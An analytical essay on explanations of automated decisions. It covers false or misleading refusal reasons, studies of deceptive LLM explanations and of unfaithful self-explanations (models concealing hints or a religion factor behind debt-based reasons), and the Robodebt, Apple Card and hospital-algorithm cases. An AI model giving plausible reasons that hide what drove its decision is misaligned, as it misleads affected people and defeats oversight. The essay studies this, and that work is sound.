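Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and others in which people given inadequate explanations believed they understood a system, then rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. A lender evaluating its explanations should therefore ask people to use them before asking whether they like them.

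## Explanations that mislead

A misleading explanation, unlike an empty one, gives a refused applicant wrong information. She may then pay off the wrong debt, contest the wrong fact or drop a complaint that would have succeeded. The decision maker may state a false reason or select reasons that are true but minor. The system itself may also produce plausible reasons that did not affect the decision.

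### One refusal in three letters

Suppose that a lender requires 600 points for a loan and an applicant scores 560. Her postcode cost her 45 points, her credit card balance 10 and her short time in her job 5, while her income cost her nothing. Without the deduction for her postcode, she would have scored 605 and got the loan. The lender could write to her in any of these ways:

- A false reason: "We declined your application because your income is too low for the amount you requested."
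- True but minor reasons: "We declined your application because of your credit card balance and the short time you have been in your job."
- A plausible story: "Although your income is steady, your debts are high in relation to it, and we are not confident that you could manage further repayments."

Her card balance and short time in the job did count against her. But if she paid off the card and stayed in the job long enough to recover both deductions, she would score 575 and the lender would refuse her again.

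If the lender uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to decide on applications and write the replies, the story about her debts could come from the model. Suppose her postcode tips this model's decision too. If she had lived elsewhere, the model would have approved the loan and described the same debts as manageable. This could happen without anyone at the lender meaning to deceive her, or even knowing that the postcode mattered.

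Choosing which reasons to give is hard even for an honest lender. US credit rules require lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons for a refusal, and in practice lenders give no more than four. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that the rules don't define a principal reason and that the official guidance suggests two ways to find one. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

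Suppose a rejected credit applicant got 20 points for credit history and 30 for income. Compared with people who barely passed, who average 35 and 40, she falls further short on credit history. Compared with all applicants, who average 38 and 60, she falls further short on income. Either reason would be accurate, but one would lead her to work on her credit history and the other on her income.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank refusing a loan. A bank has little reason to be candid if it expects the customer to use its explanation against it. A decision maker can produce explanations that hide the real basis of a system's decisions from the people checking it. Lind and colleagues gave a similar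 warning in 1990, that authorities could use hearings to deceive.

### False explanations of the news

Researchers have tested how well false explanations persuade people, though not explanations of refusals. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI system gave them feedback and they could revise their answer. About half the feedback was honest, and the rest deceptively labelled true headlines false or false ones true.

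For 289 participants, the feedback was only a label, such as "This is true". The other 300 also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had made it complete the sentences "This is true because..." and "This is false because..." for each headline, whichever was correct. These are the average revised ratings, calculated from the study's regression results:

| | Honest label | Honest label with explanation | Deceptive label | Deceptive label with explanation |
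|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the shift in belief came from the label. Compared with an honest label, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation shifted each rating by another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, which was enough for people to believe the false headlines slightly more than the true ones.

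Participants also changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This doesn't show that lies are inherently more convincing, because someone who already doubts a false headline has little room to change their rating when an honest explanation confirms the doubt, and much more when a deceptive one contradicts it. The comparison was also unplanned.

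Another 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines. Deceptive labels changed their beliefs even more, but adding explanations had no detectable further effect. The trivia results may be less reliable, because at least one item seems to be wrong. Planes' black boxes are bright orange, but an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and gives the box being bright orange as an example of a deceptive explanation.

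Logically invalid explanations deceived people less than valid ones when the headline was false, by 0.35 points (p = .02), but validity made no detectable difference when the headline was true. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. The comparison rests on only 28 deceptive explanations, roughly half of them invalid, so a few unusual headlines could have affected it.

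Personal traits gave little protection. People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less vulnerable. Those who trusted AI more were more easily misled by deceptive labels, but distrusting AI did not protect people from the added effect of an explanation. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were more likely to believe it when it came with a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the feedback, so a convincing explanation may instead have made them feel better informed.

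The experiment concerns beliefs about news and trivia, so it is only indirect evidence about decisions that affect a person. As in the tests of empty explanations, the participants had little to lose. Another difference is that a refused loan applicant knows some facts, such as her income, better than the lender does and can spot a mistake about them.

Logic will not help the loan applicant much, though. "Your income is below our minimum for this loan" is a valid reason for refusing her, but to find out whether it is true, she would have to know the lender's minimum and whether the lender applied it to her. The participants could have looked up a headline afterwards, but an applicant can't look up how a lender reached its decision. A false reason, like an empty one, serves the lender as long as it keeps her from appealing.

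### When a model explains its own answer

GPT-3's explanations gave reasons why a headline was true or false, but did not describe how the system had chosen its label. A lender that asks a language model to justify a refusal wants an account of how the model reached its decision, which researchers call a self-explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) separates two easily confused qualities. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one identifies what drove the decision.

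Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that biased prompts could sway a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar test of two models trained to write out their reasoning, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers added hints about the answer to test questions, and the models often revealed a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it.

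Other early work found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) concluded that people cannot generally trust models' self-explanations. The measurements are also uncertain. In *Lie to Me* (2026), measured faithfulness was 69.7% with one automated method of judging whether models had acknowledged hints and 82.6% with another.

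In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions, which are less artificial than planted hints. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's sex or how formal the writing was, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that factor as a reason. They counted a factor as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

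All seven models in one study had biases that their explanations did not reliably mention. In one pair of loan applications, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The refusal described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while the approval described the same ratio as an acceptable risk. Across 2,500 applications, minority religious affiliation raised the model's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but only 12.4% of its responses where the decision changed cited religion.

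Arcuschin and colleagues found that all the unstated preferences for sex favoured women, and all those for race or ethnicity favoured minorities. They warn that other details in the applications could have affected which group was favoured. They use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or not. The method can miss influences that nobody thinks to test, and the loan applications were synthetic.

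An effect of 3.7 points is a net change of 37 decisions in every 1,000, so most applicants would have got the same result either way. The reason the model gave them may have been accurate. But an applicant who was refused because of religion would get a letter about debt that looked just like everyone else's.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether an employee would soon leave a company. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

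(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of prediction errors that an explanation eliminates. If predictions are right 80% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one, the score is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

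Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model swerved and killed the men again.

Mayne and colleagues found that, in the income cases, misleading explanations became more common when a person's education was changed, but not when their sex, race or age was. They think most failures happen because complicated reasoning is hard to describe, not because the explanations hide prejudice. This is compatible with the results of Arcuschin and colleagues, because a factor that changes three or four decisions in 100 barely affects how well an explanation predicts decisions on average, even though it determines the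 outcome for those few people.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning can be useful for safety analysis without recording every step that led to an answer. This is a fair point for someone studying a model across thousands of cases, but a refused applicant has only one explanation and needs it to be accurate about her own case. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) adds that if facile explanations win people's trust, those people may demand fewer explanations later.

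### What would expose a false explanation

The simplest safeguard is a record made at the time of the decision. For the points-based loan, it would contain the application as the system read it, the version of the system, the passing score and the points for each factor. Anyone comparing this record with the letter would see that the applicant lost no points for income and 45 for her postcode. For a language model, the record would preserve the explanation about her debts and allow someone to run the case again, but it would not show whether the explanation was true.

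A checker can then change the factor named in the letter. If doubling the applicant's income leaves her score at 560, the letter about income was false. If clearing her card balance raises her score to 570, the balance did affect her score, but too little to explain the refusal. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests language models in a similar way. The researchers ask a model what change to the input would reverse its answer, then make that change and check whether the answer flips.

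Changing only the named factors would never reveal the postcode's effect, so the checker also has to vary factors the letter leaves out. A stated reason can also be true even if changing that factor alone doesn't reverse the refusal. If a lender rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy and everyone without an income, a person with both problems has two genuine reasons for her refusal, and removing only one would not get her the loan.

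Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. If a model approves an identical application 60% of the time, two runs will disagree 48% of the time. A checker would have to run each version of the application many times and compare the approval rates.

Comparing many people's cases can expose a false explanation that one person couldn't detect alone. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) describes a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them some other reason. Someone who hears only their own explanation can't tell whether the bouncer is lying, so associations that investigate discrimination send several people who differ only in the suspect feature and see who gets in. *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) describes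 how a decision maker could tell two people that different rules settled the same decision, a deception they might discover by comparing explanations. But Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that an observer who collects several explanations and looks for contradictions will usually miss the deception.

An independent body with access to the system could do all of this. Bordt and colleagues argue that examiners with such access would usually do better to test the decisions directly than the explanations. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a tool that reruns each hiring decision to see whether details linked to a protected characteristic, such as sex, lowered the score. An auditor could run it on a batch of past decisions, or an employer could use it to send suspect rejections to a human before they become final. The tool also reports how many points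 a candidate lost and why, which would give the candidate something specific to challenge.

Auditors need timely access. *Data Patching* (2026) notes that they need a specific system to examine and some view of its inputs and outputs, and that their findings may no longer apply once the system changes. An auditor who examines a refusal a year later therefore needs the version of the system that made the decision, as well as the case file from that time.

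An affected person can rarely carry out any of these checks alone. The lender holds the records. To rerun her case, she would have to apply again with a false postcode or income, and by then the lender may have updated its system. She might ask a few friends about their applications, but she can't see the thousands of files that would show a pattern, and she can't order an audit. If she had a right to see her own record, she could find out that the reason given about her income was false, but she still couldn't see what drove a language model's decision.

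Better-written explanations may not solve this. In *The explanation dialogues*, experts on data protection law examined explanations of a bank's automated decision and found them hard to understand, incomplete and inadequate for contesting the decision or checking whether it was lawful. Yet the experts raised no concern about a conflict of interest between the bank and its customer, the problem that worries Bordt and colleagues.

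### Officials also find their reasons afterwards

*AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on Anthropic's results, gives the common reply that people rationalise too. Danry and colleagues cite cognitive scientists who think people use explanations largely to justify beliefs they already hold. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because he dislikes the neighbourhood may sincerely believe that the applicant's debts were the reason. Zerilli and colleagues used the same point to argue against holding machines to a higher standard than people.

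But a reason found afterwards can still justify a decision, whatever caused it. Suppose the officer cites the applicant's debts. A supervisor can check whether they exceed the lender's limit and whether the lender applies that limit to everyone. If both are true, the lender would have refused her anyway. If other people with the same debts got loans, the reason doesn't justify the refusal, even if the officer sincerely believed it. Claude Sonnet 4's remarks about debt fail this test, because the model approved an application with the same finances after one sentence about religion was changed.

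The reply therefore supports checking officials' reasons more carefully, not checking machines' reasons less. An official can answer questions about a decision and face consequences for lying. Nobody can hold a model responsible in that way, but a model is easier to test than an official, as Mullainathan's comparison with judges suggests.

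## Do complaints lead to real faults? Robodebt, Apple Card and a hospital algorithm

If people ask for reasons partly because they suspect a mistake, a surge of complaints about a system should be a sign that it needs checking. Three well-documented incidents let us compare the complaints with what investigators found. Australians complained about Robodebt, a benefits system that was badly wrong, and the government kept it running for almost three more years. In the United States, complaints about the Apple Card led to an investigation that found no unlawful discrimination. A US hospital algorithm did put Black patients at a disadvantage, but nobody asked about it.

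### Robodebt: how averaging created false debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people it might have overpaid. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually holds only a total for the year. The system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often the whole financial year, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

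Suppose, in a simplified version of the rules, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and draws the full $500 for the other 13 fortnights. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. But her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, and someone earning that much would be entitled to only $50. The system calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850. A 10% "recovery fee", which the system often added automatically, brings the total to $6,435.

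Averaging doesn't harm someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who examined the method for the later public inquiry wrote on the blog Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't line up.

Before Robodebt, the department had compared tax records with benefit records for years, and staff had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases and, if necessary, asked employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department planned about 783,000 cases for 2016–17 and left the people concerned to prove the system wrong.

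### What the letters left out

Richard Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated complaints about the scheme. He reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that the first letter gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income, but did not explain that the system might average the figure or how that could affect a debt. Until January 2017, the letter also omitted the phone number of the team that handled these cases. A Royal Commission into the scheme later found that staff had deliberately left the number out to force people online. The Commission's overview, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), adds that nobody could understand how the department had calculated a debt, because the debt notices gave no explanation.

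Glenn investigated a complaint from "Mr S", who had worked irregular shifts as a security guard and said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed the income figure online because it was correct for the year. The department then told him he owed $3,777.43. When he later supplied more details of his earnings, it cut the debt to zero. Nobody had told him about the step that turned the correct annual figure into a false debt.

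"Ms H" got a demand for $5,874.53 because her former employer had reported her as working all year, though she had left in November. She sent bank statements and her contract, and tried to get payslips from the business, which had changed hands several times. Staff told her she could do nothing without the payslips, and a debt collector demanded the money. The department's own files showed it had checked her leaving date with the employer six years earlier. It eventually cancelled the debt.

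People could also get a correction without an explanation. "Ms D" asked the system to reassess her debt of $2,203.24 and said she got a text message at 2 a.m. upholding it. A staff member later reduced the debt to $332.21, but she still did not know why.

### How the government handled the complaints

Some complaints identified the exact fault. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the responsible minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Newspapers ran many similar stories. According to the Commission's overview, the government responded by attacking its critics in the media and maintaining that the system had not changed.

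Yet there were few formal complaints. In an answer published by the Parliament of Australia, the Ombudsman's office counted 331 in the five months to March 2017. By late January, the department had already used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, about 300 people for every complaint the office counted. The department told Glenn that it had itself received fewer than one complaint for every 100 letters it sent. Glenn pointed out that many people had instead asked for a reassessment, which the department did not record as a complaint.

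About 20% of cases ended without a debt after the person gave an explanation, roughly the same share as under the old manual checks. Glenn objected to critics who called this an error rate. But we can't tell from this figure how many of the remaining debts were right. In an early trial, only about 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter. If 40 people out of 100 reply and 20 of them show that they owe nothing, the other 60 get debts that nobody has checked. The department can still report a figure of 20%, although half the cases it discussed with people were wrong.

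Glenn recommended clearer letters and more help, but was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. That was a large qualification, because the department lacked people's actual fortnightly earnings. The Commission found that the Ombudsman's office had decided not to question the legality of averaging in its report. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that averaging was legal.

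Officials had misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legality. In late 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier legal advice in 2017, senior Social Services officials handed over the warning but falsely said that the scheme had since changed to deal with the problem. In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) was still reporting "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations.

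Some people appealed to a tribunal and won because an average could not prove what they had earned. The department recalculated those people's debts but otherwise ignored the decisions, so the fault remained for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish the decisions, so the next person with the same problem could not learn that somebody had already won.

In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the government a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, which the government never had finalised. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt, but only after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court. The government stopped relying on averages that November, five years after its own lawyers' warning and almost three years after the surge in complaints.

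### Findings, compensation and accountability

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations included giving people affected by automated decisions a clear path to review, having departments explain in plain language how such systems work, and letting independent experts examine the rules. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions, publication of significant tribunal decisions, and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman.

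In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a new settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, asserted against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it had promised to refund this money and cancel the outstanding debts, and it had paid $112 million under an earlier settlement. The new settlement adds $475 million in compensation.

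People whose money was taken unlawfully can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without giving evidence of harm. Those who paid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. Some relatives can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a debt contributed to. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, and individually assessed payments will begin in mid-2028, more than eleven years after the first wave of complaints.

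The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

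### Apple Card: a fault that investigators did not find

Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got credit and how much. That November a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He said customer service could not explain the difference, and he blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they shared all their accounts and assets. He added that it was "Hard to get to a human for a correction", as quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

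The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated, and its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) drew on several thousand pages of records, interviews with people who had complained, and data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department used regression analysis, a statistical method that can compare men and women who are alike in other recorded ways, and found similar outcomes for those with equivalent credit characteristics. It found no sign that the bank had deliberately treated women differently, and no unlawful disadvantage to women from rules that looked neutral.

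It also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The bank could name lawful factors in every case, such as income, debts and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but lenders look at each person's own credit record. Spouses' records often differ, for instance when only one is named on the mortgage.

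The regulator did criticise how the bank treated its customers. US law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, so people with low limits had little idea why. The bank also made customers wait six months before they could appeal. The regulator thought a quicker review would have given people "a greater sense of fair treatment". Within days of the tweets, the bank reviewed the two wives' files, raised their limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. Apple and the bank later published more about how they assess applications, and started a programme that tells some rejected applicants how to get approved.

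Better explanations might well have prevented much of the anger, and they would also have given people something specific to dispute. For example, a woman who learned that her limit was low because the mortgage was in her husband's name could have argued that she paid half of it.

The regulator's comparison would not settle that argument. Suppose women with short credit records repay as reliably as men with long ones, because many of them have been paying shared bills in a husband's name. A bank that gives everyone with a short record a low limit would underestimate these women. Yet a comparison of women and men with short records would show no difference in their limits. The regulator warned that lawful credit data can carry forward past discrimination. It found that the bank had not broken fair-lending law, which leaves open whether credit records fairly measure women's ability to repay.

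### A hospital algorithm that nobody asked about

American health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated needs, and many use commercial software to choose those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital.

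The algorithm used past insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra help, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their medical records.

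Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers estimated that if the hospital had selected equally sick patients of both races, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

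The fault arose because the algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that this was partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care and less reason to trust doctors. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only those predictions would have passed it. When the researchers and the manufacturer had it predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score shrank by 84%.

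Patients had no reason to demand an explanation because they did not know that an algorithm had scored them. They had not applied for the programme, so nobody sent them a refusal. A patient who found out and asked might have heard that the hospital expected her care to cost less than other patients'. That explanation would have been faithful, but it would not have shown her that Black patients in general had to be sicker to qualify.

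### Demand and fault compared

| | Demand for an explanation | What investigators found | What exposed or tested the suspected fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Strong in public, though few formal complaints per debt | Unlawful and often false debts | Internal legal advice, tribunal decisions and court cases |
| Apple Card | Strong within days | No unlawful discrimination, but poor explanations and a slow appeal process | A regulator's analysis of nearly 400,000 applicants |
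| Hospital algorithm | None from the patients it scored | Black patients had to be sicker to qualify | Researchers' comparison of scores with medical records |

These cases show that people can strongly demand an explanation when a system has a serious fault or when their suspicion is unfounded, and that a serious fault can exist without anyone demanding an explanation. They can't show how often each happens, because all three became famous through a public outcry or a striking discovery, and a system that works well and draws no complaints is rarely investigated. Even if nine in ten complaints were justified, there would still be unfounded ones like those about Apple Card.

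### What keeps people quiet and what makes them complain

People can't complain about a decision they don't know about. That was true of the hospital patients and, for a time, of many people with Robodebts. The department tried to contact people through old postal addresses and online accounts they no longer checked, and some first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

Others know about a decision but have nothing to compare it with. A person with a false debt could not see that thousands of others had one too, and might have assumed that she had made a mistake years earlier. Wong and Weiner found that people tend to look for the causes of failure in themselves, which suggests that many would blame their own mistakes.

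Complaining also takes time and money. People had to find payslips that were sometimes five or more years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. "Ms C", another person in Glenn's report, wrote to a minister that she had missed shifts while spending hours on the phone to the department, then lost her job because of the stress. She eventually stopped dealing with the department. Her debt later fell from $4,386.09 to $507.55.

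Fear and shame have a similar effect. Some people did not want to ask a former employer for records because it meant revealing that they had been on benefits. The Commission said the scheme made many people "feel like criminals", and some probably paid money they did not owe because they could not face proving otherwise. Many did not come forward even when compensation was on offer. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that about 125,000 people had registered as claimants, less than a third of the 433,000 against whom the government had asserted debts, though some of the others may have had little to claim.

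The Apple Card complainants faced few of these obstacles. Spouses could easily compare their limits with each other's. Almost all those who complained to the regulator had expected better terms because of their experience with other lenders, and most of those who first raised concerns had not had trouble getting credit. Someone used to being refused might not have questioned a low limit. Few customers have Wozniak's audience or could expect a bank to reconsider within days.

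Publicity prompts complaints too. "Mr R" found his Robodebt letters only because news coverage made him check his account, and he turned out to owe nothing. But the Ombudsman's office heard from many people who wrongly believed their debts came from the new system. A rise in complaints may therefore result from news coverage as much as from a change in the system.

### How far complaints can serve as a signal

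The number of complaints is a poor measure of how faulty a system is, because it depends so much on who notices a decision and who is able to dispute it. An investigator who compared totals across systems could examine Apple Card before the hospital algorithm. The hiring experiment is another reason for caution, because job seekers did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes.

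The content of complaints is more useful than their number. One complaint that averaging had spread a casual worker's pay over months without work described a fault that could affect anyone with irregular earnings. The department could have checked this with a calculation like the one above, without waiting for more complaints. "My wife's limit is lower than mine" was weaker evidence, because either discrimination or an ordinary difference in credit records could explain it, but it still justified asking the bank for its data.

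Silence is the hardest response to interpret, because an agency can't learn whether unchallenged decisions are right by studying only the challenged ones. Glenn suggested that the department test a sizeable sample of debts, including those of people who had never replied. If a fifth of all debts were wrong, fully checking 300 chosen at random would find about 60 errors, whether or not anyone had complained.

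A sample of this kind would have exposed Robodebt, because investigators could have compared each debt with payslips. It would have exposed the hospital algorithm's fault only if investigators had known to compare patients' scores with how ill they were. Researchers found the fault only by making that comparison, because each score could be a reasonable forecast of the patient's costs.

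## What an explanation can prove about a refused loan

The researchers who found the hospital algorithm's fault had the records of almost 50,000 patients, which is far more evidence than a single refusal letter provides. Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, and lends if the estimate is above 0.80. It might choose that threshold because a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, so lending at exactly 0.80 would break even. One applicant has an income of €28,000 on file and scores 0.76. The bank refuses her and tells her, truthfully, that it would have approved her with an income of €31,000.

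### What she can do with the answer

If she does earn €28,000, this counterfactual explanation gives her recourse, because she knows that another €3,000 a year would have been enough. When recourse works well, a higher income not only changes the decision but also makes her more likely to repay.

Following the advice may not get her the loan. A program that searches for counterfactual explanations usually changes one or two inputs and keeps the rest fixed, but in real life inputs change together. If she gets to €31,000 by changing employers, the model may lower her score for being new in her job. Huang and Grote note that such an explanation describes what would have to be different, but not how to get there. The bank may also have replaced its model by the time she gets her raise.

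Nothing in the letter suggests that the refusal was a mistake. Any bank with a threshold refuses some people who fall just below it, and many of them would have been approved with a slightly higher income. A sound model and a faulty one could both have produced the figure of €31,000.

### Two ways to be wrong about her

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish a decision that misjudges the person from one that misjudges what her data warrant. The difference is easier to see with three symbols:

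- y is 1 if she would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. Nobody can observe this when she applies.
- p is the true share of people with her data who would repay.
- q is the bank's estimate of p, which its model calculates from the data on file. Here it is 0.76.

The bank lends to an applicant if it estimates her probability of repaying at above 0.80. Freiesleben and colleagues call its decision epistemically contestable if the bank would have decided differently had it known the true probability that someone with her data repays. They call it normatively contestable if the bank refuses her when she would have repaid, or lends to her when she will not repay. "Normative" here refers to the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not its policy is morally right.

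Her refusal could belong to any of these four cases:

| Share of people with her data who repay (p) | Would she repay? | Does the refusal misjudge her data? | Does it misjudge her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | No | No | No |
| 0.76 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.85 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second case is very common. If 100 applicants each have a true 0.76 chance of repaying, the bank refuses them all, although about 76 would have repaid. The bank read their data correctly, and it accepted that it would refuse such applicants when it chose its threshold. An applicant who says "I would have paid it back" may well be right even if the bank followed its policy perfectly.

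### Why common methods find only an error nearby

Many researchers have hoped that people could catch a model's mistakes by comparing its explanations with common sense. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants. It rejected one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, although asking for more should hardly make someone a better risk.

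The example is extreme. The tree classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have scored about 70%, the share of good risks in the data. The researchers also picked the rejected applicant who had come closest to approval.

Even this absurd result doesn't prove that the applicant deserved the loan. If two nearly identical people should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the decisions is wrong, possibly the approval. Suppose that €3,000 of income is too small a difference to matter, and that p is 0.76 at €28,000 and 0.78 at €31,000. If the model wrongly scores the second applicant at 0.81, correcting the error would mean refusing both.

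Two other popular methods have the same limitation. One of them, LIME, changes an applicant's data slightly many times, records the scores, and fits a simple formula that gives each input a weight. If extra income lowers her score and the formula fits well, some of the model's estimates for applicants like her must be wrong, but all the decisions could still be right. For example, suppose the scores fall from 0.77 to 0.75 as income rises, while the true chance of repayment rises from 0.70 to 0.72. Every estimate is wrong, but the bank should still refuse everyone.

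Anchors looks for a short list of facts that almost always settles the model's decision for people like the applicant, such as a large loan and less than two years in a job. She may know of a rule that supports the opposite decision, such as that people whose savings exceed the loan should get it. If that rule is correct, the model misjudges some people who fit both descriptions. Freiesleben and colleagues show that such errors are not enough to overturn a decision, but their counterexample is a person whom the second rule doesn't cover. If the rule is correct and does cover the applicant, she can use it to prove that the bank misjudged her data, so she doesn't need an explanation of the model.

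Huang and Grote set a lower standard, under which evidence is good enough for contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, even if not a reversal. A strange enough explanation could meet that standard. But most models make errors somewhere, so a bank that reviewed every case with an error nearby would have to review a great many.

### Her income was really €32,000

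Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can do more. The first is that the bank used wrong information. Suppose the applicant has payslips proving that she was earning €32,000 when she applied, and that this figure would have put her above the threshold. If the model is right about what each set of data warrants, her correct data warranted a loan and the refusal was a mistake. The bank could deny this only by doubting the model it uses for everyone else.

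She still has to show that the model would approve her at €32,000. The letter mentions only €31,000, and a model as erratic as the German tree might approve her at that income and refuse her again at a slightly higher one. So the bank has to correct her income and anything it calculated from it, such as her debt-to-income ratio, and run her application again. If the new score is 0.82, I see no good reason for the bank to keep refusing her. She might default, but the bank takes that chance with everyone else who scores 0.82.

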